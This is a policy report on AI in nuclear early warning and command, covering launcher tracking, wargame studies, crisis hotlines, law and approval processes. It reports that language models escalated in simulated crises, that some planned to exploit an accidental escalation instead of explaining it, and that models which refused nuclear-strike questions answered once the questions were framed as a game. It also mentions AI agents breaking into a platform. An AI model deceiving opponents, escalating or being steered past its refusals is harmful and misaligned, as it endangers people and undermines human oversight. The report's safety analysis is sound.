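Mobile missile launchers and submarines protect a country's ability to retaliate because an adversary doesn't know where they are. AI could weaken that protection by searching satellite images, radar data and underwater recordings faster than people can.

More frequent satellite sightings shrink the area in which a mobile launcher could be. An hour after a satellite last saw it, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle covers only about 55 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further. But a launcher that had been found could still move 25 kilometres if an attacking missile took 30 minutes to arrive, so the attacker would have to keep tracking it and redirect the warhead in flight, or use many warheads.

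An attacker would also have to find nearly all of its target's launchers. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, about five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent each, that chance rises to 37 per cent. Countries with few weapons are more exposed. A country with one missile submarine at sea would lose its whole force on patrol if an adversary found and sank it.

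No public evidence shows that any state can continuously track an adversary's missile submarines. Saalman's survey cites reports that a Chinese satellite used AI to track an American aircraft carrier, but a carrier is much larger than a submarine and stays on the surface.

However, a state could act on the fear that its forces are vulnerable, even without proof. It might disperse its launchers earlier in a crisis, let more junior commanders order a launch, or plan to fire on warning. Each of these makes a false alarm more dangerous. An attacker that overestimated its tracking software could also wrongly believe that a disarming strike would work. States could reduce the fear by using decoys and keeping more submarines at sea, though these measures are expensive and hard for small nuclear powers.

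### Language models in simulated crises

In an influential early study of language models in wargames, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models such as GPT-4 run imaginary countries over two simulated weeks. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of date.

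Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 two-player games. The models led imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

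| Model | Reached limited nuclear use or higher | Reached a threat against cities or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 per cent of games that press accounts describe as including nuclear strikes may include some with only threats. Payne gives that figure both for games in which each side made nuclear signals, such as announcing that it might use the weapons, and for games with "tactical nuclear use". Both figures could be right, since each would be 20 of the 21 games. But the second category covers every option above a certain level of escalation, and two of those options are only threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a state threatened strategic attack without the full effects of nuclear war. If these were the only cases without a strike, at least 17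 games, or 81 per cent, included one.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one. Payne included such accidents to imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts. The opponent saw the action but did not know it was accidental, and some models planned to exploit the confusion instead of explaining the mistake.

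GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a test without a deadline could make a model look safer than it would be in a real warning crisis.

The rules also encouraged escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a more forceful action than its opponent, and territory decided the winner. Strategic threats had their full effect only after one side had used nuclear weapons. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from symbolic restraint to surrender, but the rules gave them little reason to. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show that AI is more aggressive than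 people would be under the same rules. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding.

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is a useful check, although it isn't a replication. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 written crisis scenarios and asked them to recommend no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or conventional or nuclear force. They repeated every prompt five times, with the options in random order. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, the rules of the exercise probably explain more of the large gap in nuclear use between them than the model does.

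The results also show that a single answer is unreliable. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to national survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by up to eight percentage points.

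How a model responds to a question about nuclear strikes can depend on the language it reasons in and how the question is framed. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two imaginary countries compete for a resource, and nine models choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question became a move in an academic game, so a military can't count on such refusals as a safeguard.

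These studies tested models that made or recommended decisions, whereas an advisory tool in an intelligence agency would more often summarise evidence or list options. None of them tested whether a model can distinguish an exercise from preparations for war. Their results still suggest that staff who use a model to draft options should run the same question several times, vary the wording and the deadline, and show a leader the spread of answers. If one answer in five is a nuclear threat, showing only that answer would give it far too much weight. Companies have since released newer models, which would need their own tests.

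### Threats backed by automation

A state might connect AI warning directly to its weapons to make its threats more believable. In theory, an adversary may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war, but an automated system would carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three British surveys.

Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030. In one version, Putin vaguely warned NATO against missile or air attacks on Russian forces. In another, he explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation but kept the final decision himself. In a third, AI would automatically launch a nuclear weapon if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the use of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should attack anyway.

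| Survey | Effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Raised it by 12.3 percentage points | Lowered it |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Raised it | No statistically significant effect |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No statistically significant effect | Lowered support by about 9 percentage points |

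The table compares automated threats with explicit threats that left the decision to Putin. Only the first survey told respondents that a computer would make the final decision, which may explain some of the weaker results in the later surveys. The members of parliament didn't think automation made nuclear use more likely, yet they were less willing to defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain about what a machine would do, or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

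The surveys can't show how a government would behave in a crisis. Respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which would be hard to establish in reality. But in the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points. This points to a troubling incentive to automate, because a leader might expect an adversary who fears an accident to give way. In the scenario, the trigger is the warning system itself, so a false radar track could cause the nuclear strike that the threat was supposed to make unnecessary.

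### How better warning could lower the risk

AI could also reduce the risk of escalation. A state that trusts its warning system has less reason to alert its forces early or fire on doubtful evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz cite scholars who think AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and help verify arms control agreements from satellite images.

The best direct evidence is the study in which Northrop Grumman's software reduced false tracks, though nobody has published evidence that it shortened an actual alarm. Even a modest time saving could matter. Barrett and colleagues estimate how long officers need to resolve a false alarm. If AI halved that time, the share of false alarms still unresolved when an apparent submarine attack forced a decision would fall from about 40 to 16 per cent.

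The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the *Vincennes* shooting also support the use of narrow tools that help crews interpret sensors, but they provide much less support for software that estimates a rival's intentions.

Software that reassures one state can threaten its rival. If it finds mobile launchers in satellite images, it could show a leader that no attack is coming, but it could also help that leader destroy the launchers. The rival can't tell which use is intended, because it sees the same satellites either way and can't inspect the software. Improving only the detection of missiles in flight is safer, because it helps a country recognise an attack without helping it find its rival's hidden forces.

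### Breakers between states

| Breaker | What it might interrupt | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | An exchange of alerts, or retaliation for a mistaken launch | The other side may not answer or believe the message | In use between Washington and Moscow since 1963 |
| Launch notification | An alarm caused by a test or research rocket | The notice may not reach the warning crew | US-Soviet agreement signed in 1988 |
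| Shared warning data | A false alarm with no real missile | A state planning an attack could falsify its data | Tried temporarily around New Year 2000 |
| CATALINK | A loss of communications during a crisis | States have to adopt it together | Proposal |
| US-China AI incident channel | A misread AI accident | Its scope and triggers are unclear | Announced in September 2026, being set up in November |

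The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between their leaders had taken many hours to arrive. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. This rule suits AI because neither side has to know whether software, a sensor or an intruder caused the problem.

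A working hotline is of little use if nobody answers. In 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, American officials struggled for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Governments could agree in advance to acknowledge certain messages within minutes, even if only to say that officials are investigating.

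Making the message credible is a harder problem. A country that has not launched missiles will deny launching them, but so will most countries that have. If both would send the same denial, then by Bayes' theorem it should not change the recipient's estimate of the probability of an attack. A useful message therefore needs to be backed by actions that would put an attacker at a disadvantage or be hard to fake, such as visibly returning bombers to base or parking launchers where the rival's satellites can photograph them.

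**Launch notification** avoids this problem because it comes before any alarm. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe the agreement. In September 2024, China notified the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific, although no standing agreement required it to.

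Governments could send launch notices in a format that warning software can read, so that the notices reach the crew on duty. Norway's 1995 letter announcing a rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crew. The software should still display an announced missile and compare its course with the notice, because an attacker could announce a test to hide the first missile of an attack. Launch notices would not prevent false alarms that begin inside a computer.

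Shared warning data could help states recognise false alarms. Around New Year 2000, American and Russian officers watched missile-warning data together at an air force base in Colorado in case the date change caused computer errors. A joint centre was meant to make such exchanges permanent, but it never opened. A permanent exchange could show a country with an alarm on its screens that its rival's sensors had detected nothing. However, a rival that was attacking could remove its missiles from the data. Data from a third country's satellites would be harder to falsify, although states might fear revealing what their sensors can detect.

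**CATALINK** is a crisis messaging system proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research organisation, to link the leaders of nuclear states. It would use simple, secure devices and several communication routes, so it could keep working when the internet or ordinary networks failed. Governments could examine its open-source technology for hidden weaknesses. CATALINK would be most useful after attacks had damaged other links, including in the 25 minutes after a mistaken launch. It wouldn't help if leaders refused to answer or didn't believe what they read.

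The **US-China AI incident channel** came out of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the accompanying talks would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions nuclear weapons.

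Reports of a November speech by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, indicate limited progress between the US and China. According to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which cites the official text, the two governments were still creating a direct channel for communication about AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

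VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how such a channel might work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, expects one trigger to be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. This has become a practical concern since agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. If an agent entered a military network by accident, the country that owned the network could think the other was preparing to disable it. A prompt warning could help, particularly if it included technical details that the recipient could check.

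Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of any incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. Reports that have to pass from a company to a regulator and then to a foreign ministry might slow an exchange of military alerts, but would arrive too late to stop a launch.

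The channel may also miss the errors most relevant to nuclear warning. A state whose software misread an exercise might not count that as an incident, and admitting it would reveal a weakness. The two governments could require a notice whenever either discovers that an AI error contributed to a change in its nuclear alert level. The notice would only have to say that the alert was a mistake and when forces would return to normal, without identifying the software. The other side could then check by satellite that they had.

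Bessent later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. It would cover far more decisions than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which concerned human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But human involvement wouldn't prevent an exchange of alerts, since people could approve every step based on a wrong assessment.

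## Who would approve such a system, and on what evidence

No public American law or international agreement specifies how well AI must perform before a state uses it for nuclear warning. Most existing commitments concern the decision to launch. A few also cover the information behind that decision, but they don't require a test. In the United States, approval therefore depends mainly on the commands that use the software and on testing bodies with limited authority over it.

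### What the laws and pledges cover

| Commitment | Operative words | Force | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | Executive policy | Warning, and arguably intelligence |
| British and French pledge, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" for actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Political pledge | Warning, and arguably intelligence |
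| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" | Statement of policy in law | Weapons and launch orders |
| US defence act for 2026 | General rules on testing and securing AI | Law | Both, but not by name |
| US defence act for 2027, Senate draft | No AI in a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Not enacted by late November 2026 | Launch decision |
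| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement | Launch decision |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "Human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems | Not legally binding | Warning, if a state counts it as part of command |

The American, British and French wording is the broadest because "informing" extends it to warning, as in General Cotton's statement. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* says the United States was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to adopt such a policy. Britain gets much of its missile warning from American satellites, so its pledge depends partly on software it doesn't control.

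Section 1638 names three things that AI should not compromise: how weapons function, how forces validate messages from their commanders, and the need for a person to act before anyone carries out the president's decision. All three concern orders going down the chain of command, so they don't cover false warnings sent up to commanders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also points out that keeping a human in the loop doesn't solve some of the problems AI creates.

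*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the 2026 act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1533 creates a team to write performance standards and testing procedures for AI across the Pentagon, and section 1512 requires a security policy that covers data poisoning. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of AI in intelligence, including public models on classified networks, so it is relevant to errors like the one about the Chinese ship. None of the provisions in the summary is specific to nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* mentions no AI rules, but both summaries are selective and may have left out a relevant provision.

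The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 goes further. It would require human supervision, a way to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and a repository of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. The House passed a different bill in July with its own programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*), so the launch ban could change or be dropped.

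The Biden-Xi statement doesn't define human control. *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, from the European Leadership Network, a European security group, proposes that human control requires, at minimum, that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, can challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. An exercise could test all of these conditions. Time would be the hardest to provide, since a president might have ten minutes to decide or no time at all.

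The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the only text in the table addressed to every nuclear-armed state. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI in their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution doesn't define a command system. Under the American definition of NC3, which includes warning, the resolution's demand for oversight covers missile detectors but probably not most intelligence analysis.

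The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine that voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. The preamble quotes pledges from the United States, China, Britain and France, but none from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

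The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968 and contains nothing on AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprinted the resolution's operative paragraphs in its *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) for the treaty's review conference that year. Review conferences work by consensus, so any of the four nuclear-armed treaty members that voted against the resolution could block similar wording in a final document. Even an agreed document would be a political commitment and would not approve or forbid any particular system.

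### Who tests and approves in the United States

The organisations closest to the software have the most say over its approval. Space Force units accept new ground systems, and a STRATCOM office controls changes to the missile-warning architecture. No public rule requires either to get an outside body's approval before adding machine learning.

The Pentagon's main independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983 so that the armed services wouldn't be the only judges of their own equipment. It concentrates on major programmes and might not examine software added to an existing ground system. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has expertise in testing AI but also promotes its use, which gives it a conflict of interest. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons, which do not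 include software that only classifies missile tracks.

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the independent office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate draft would also make the office responsible for checking that AI works "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which it could hardly do for many systems on a third of its budget. Section 1507 of the 2026 act gives some protection to the red teams that attack systems to find their weaknesses, by requiring the defence secretary to send Congress a certification before eliminating certain teams.

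The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 adds pressure to move quickly. It aims to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of public release, and it treats slow testing and certification as obstacles. It also sets up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, which might include parts of STRATCOM's instructions and the directive on autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that anyone has applied the strategy to missile warning. If someone did, the 30-day target would leave no time for a year of parallel operation.

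### The risk assessment framework

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearer approval procedure. STRATCOM, two Pentagon policy offices, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, would write a common guide to assessing AI. The CDAO and STRATCOM would then apply it to each proposed use.

The guide would cover three kinds of risk. Testers would measure how often a model invents information when given the kind of data it would handle in service, which may have to be secret. They would watch operators use the software when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system with known methods, such as poisoned training data, and observe how the software and its operators respond. The second test would fill a large gap, because the public evidence on automation bias comes from students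 and clinicians rather than warning crews.

DARPA and the CDAO would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior defence and energy officials that endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the council can create or change its subcommittees without new legislation, so the two could start on a subcommittee. The NNSA can already help other departments with AI research if they pay the full cost and the work doesn't interfere with its nuclear mission, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*.

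The proposal sets no pass mark and doesn't specify who could refuse approval. STRATCOM would help write the guide, apply it, and use the software, while the independent testing office has no role. The emphasis on invented information suits language models better than a missile-track classifier, which typically errs by assigning the wrong label. An agency could fix these problems by adding error limits for each use and giving an outside tester a veto.

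### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review examines a country's whole nuclear enterprise for ways that a weapon might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Sam Nunn, a former US senator and co-founder of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposed in March 2020 that every nuclear-armed state conduct one. The United States held a similar review in the early 1990s. The European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports that Congress ordered a new US review in December 2021. APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific specialists, reports in its own *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* that the review ended in 2024.

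That law required the defence secretary to commission outsiders to examine how safe, secure and reliable the weapons and their supporting systems were. Nothing public shows what the reviewers concluded about AI or which recommendations the Pentagon followed. The review is a useful precedent for giving outsiders access to secret systems, but it isn't yet evidence that such reviews reduce risk.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for a new generation of reviews that take account of AI. Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, people make the important judgements, and engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. AI may undermine all three assumptions. She also argues that reviewers should look beyond the command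 system to intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information that leaders see. A review team would need both developers of advanced models and nuclear operators, because people in one group seldom understand the other's work.

The main advantage of a whole-system review over the risk assessment framework is its scope. It could find that the same model had labelled a missile track and summarised the intelligence report that seemed to support it, which an office approving one tool at a time might miss. But the last American review finished two to three years after the law requiring it was passed, and a model retrained every six months would go through four or more versions in that time. Reviewers should therefore examine how a state approves and withdraws AI, and leave approving each version to a permanent testing body.

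### An assurance case for a false-track filter

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The illustrative case below concerns software like Northrop Grumman's, which would move probable false tracks to a second list that the crew can still see.

The main claim is that crews using the filter miss no more real launches and report no more false attacks than crews using the current display. Supporting this claim does not require proving that the whole warning system has an extremely low error rate.

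| Sub-claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The filter rarely rejects a real launch | Hundreds of launches that developers never used in training, with separate results for each missile family | No recording exists of a mass attack |
| Crews rescue launches that it rejects | Drills with missile tracks planted in the second list | Crews may check less as they come to trust it |
| It can't create a track or raise an alert level | Inspection of the conventional code that limits its output | A fault in later equipment could still alter a message, as in 1980 |
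| If it fails, the old display remains | Deliberate faults and timed handovers | Workload in a war with hundreds of missiles |
| The approved version is the one in use | Sealed records, and a full retest after each update | Tampering before the tests began |

The first two sub-claims depend on each other. Let r be the share of real launches that the filter rejects, c the share of those that the crew rescues, and m the share of the remaining launches that the crew misses. The total share missed is:

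r(1 − c) + (1 − r)m

Suppose crews miss 1 per cent of launches today. With the filter, they would have fewer stray tracks to look at and would miss 0.4 per cent of the launches it keeps. Both figures are invented. The table shows how many of the rejected launches crews would have to catch to miss no more launches overall than they do today.

| Launches tested without a rejection | Highest rejection rate consistent with the test, at 95% confidence | Share of rejected launches the crew must rescue |
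|---|---|---|
| 83 | 3.5% | 83% |
| 299 | 1% | 40% |
| About 500 | 0.6% | None |

The first row matches the probable number of real events in Northrop Grumman's published study. If a filter had only that evidence behind it, the crew would need to check the second list carefully, which would use up much of the time the filter was meant to save. Software that deleted tracks would need the evidence in the last row, or seven to eight years of American launch records, and even that would cover only ordinary launches.

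The approval should state in advance when the filter must come out of service. Suitable conditions would be:

- the filter rejects a real launch and the crew doesn't rescue it
- the filter rejects two real launches within twelve months, even if the crew rescues both
- somebody changes the model, a sensor or the message format without a retest
- an adversary fields a missile that testers haven't covered
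- crews fall below the required rescue rate in drills

If the filter were withdrawn, crews would return to the old display, so they would have to keep practising with it. For a new missile, the commander could suspend the filter only for tracks from the regions where the missile is based.

An assurance case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review three years later found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe. The developer of a missile-track filter should therefore write the assurance case, a separate team should try to refute it, and a named commander should sign to accept the doubts that remain.

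### How the demands rise with the use

The Federation of American Scientists ranks work on ageing warheads as less risky than decision support or early warning, though a poorly secured model could leak weapons data. The ranking below extends that idea. The most important factors are how long people have to notice an error and whether they can see it at all.

| Use | Worst likely error | Time to catch it | Minimum evidence | Suggested approval |
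|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when radar parts will fail | An avoidable outage | Days | Past maintenance records | Site engineer |
| Modelling how warheads age | Late repairs or leaked data | Months or years | Comparison with physical measurements; security tests | NNSA |
| Searching intelligence for leads | A missed or false lead | Hours or days | Comparison with analysts working without AI | Intelligence agency |
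| Assessing an adversary's intentions | An unnecessary nuclear alert | Hours or days | Traceable sources; tests on past exercises and real preparations | Agency head and outside reviewer |
| Labelling live missile tracks | A crew overlooks a missile | Minutes | Full assurance case and a year in parallel | STRATCOM commander, after independent tests |
| Hiding live missile tracks | A missile that the crew can't see | Perhaps none before radar detection | More than current tests can provide | Nobody at present |
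| Declaring an attack without a human check | A mistaken launch | Minutes | More than current tests can provide | Nobody |

Even the first row needs some care. If one program scheduled repairs for every warning radar, a single error could take several out of service at once, which might make a rival's movements that week look more threatening.

A tool can also move up the table without anyone approving it. An analyst might first ask a chatbot to find documents, then to explain what they mean and write the report. Approval should therefore cover a specific use as well as a specific model, and a new use should need a new decision.

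### Objections to an approval process

Data on which missiles a detector misses would help an attacker, so military officials could object to publishing test results. But inspectors and members of Congress with security clearances can read secret results, as the independent reviewers presumably did before 2024. A government could still publish the procedure, the number of systems it had approved or refused, and who signed each decision. It could probably publish its limit on false alarms too, since that reveals much less about how to evade detection than a miss rate does. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, but a government can sometimes release more, as the Senate's counts of false alarms from 1979 and 1980 show.

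Rivals can't verify each other's software. An inspector who examined a model wouldn't know whether its owner had replaced it the next day, and outsiders can't tell whether a state is keeping a pledge of human control. This is a strong argument against relying on an arms control treaty for warning software, but a weak one against national approval, because a state benefits from avoiding its own false alarms even if its rival does nothing. The European Leadership Network (2026), in a joint statement informed by talks with nuclear-armed states, makes this point about fail-safe reviews, which don't require "any negotiation, treaty, or verification".

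States could still exchange methods. APLN says it and the European Leadership Network have held fail-safe workshops in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain and produced agreed summaries. The workshops suggest that specialists can discuss safeguards without revealing secret designs. Because the partners were non-governmental, however, the workshops don't show that any of those governments will hold a review.

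Delay is a more practical problem. An adversary may field a new missile while testers are still examining the software meant to recognise it. The present system also makes errors, and at the claimed 80 per cent reduction, keeping it for another year would leave crews with about 62,000 stray tracks that the filter could have removed. However, crews already handle that load, and the old display stays in use during a parallel trial, so the country loses only the improvement. Low-risk uses could get approval much faster. For an urgent update, crews could see the new model's labels beside the approved version's until the full tests were complete, with neither model able to hide a track.

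Some people want to keep AI out of warning altogether, and they have good reasons. No test can prove that false attack reports are as rare as they need to be, nobody has published a trial showing that AI helps working crews, and using the same model for infrared and radar can stop them from being independent checks on each other. A ban would also be easier to explain to a rival than an error rate.

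But a ban would have to define AI. If early warning sensors already use simpler forms of it, as the Federation of American Scientists reports, a state might have to remove software that works. A ban covering only missile warning would leave out intelligence analysis, where the one publicly reported near miss occurred. A narrower rule would bar learned software from confirming an attack, raising an alert level or hiding tracks, but would allow it to label tracks if a trial showed that crews performed better with it. If no trial showed a benefit, the existing software should stay.
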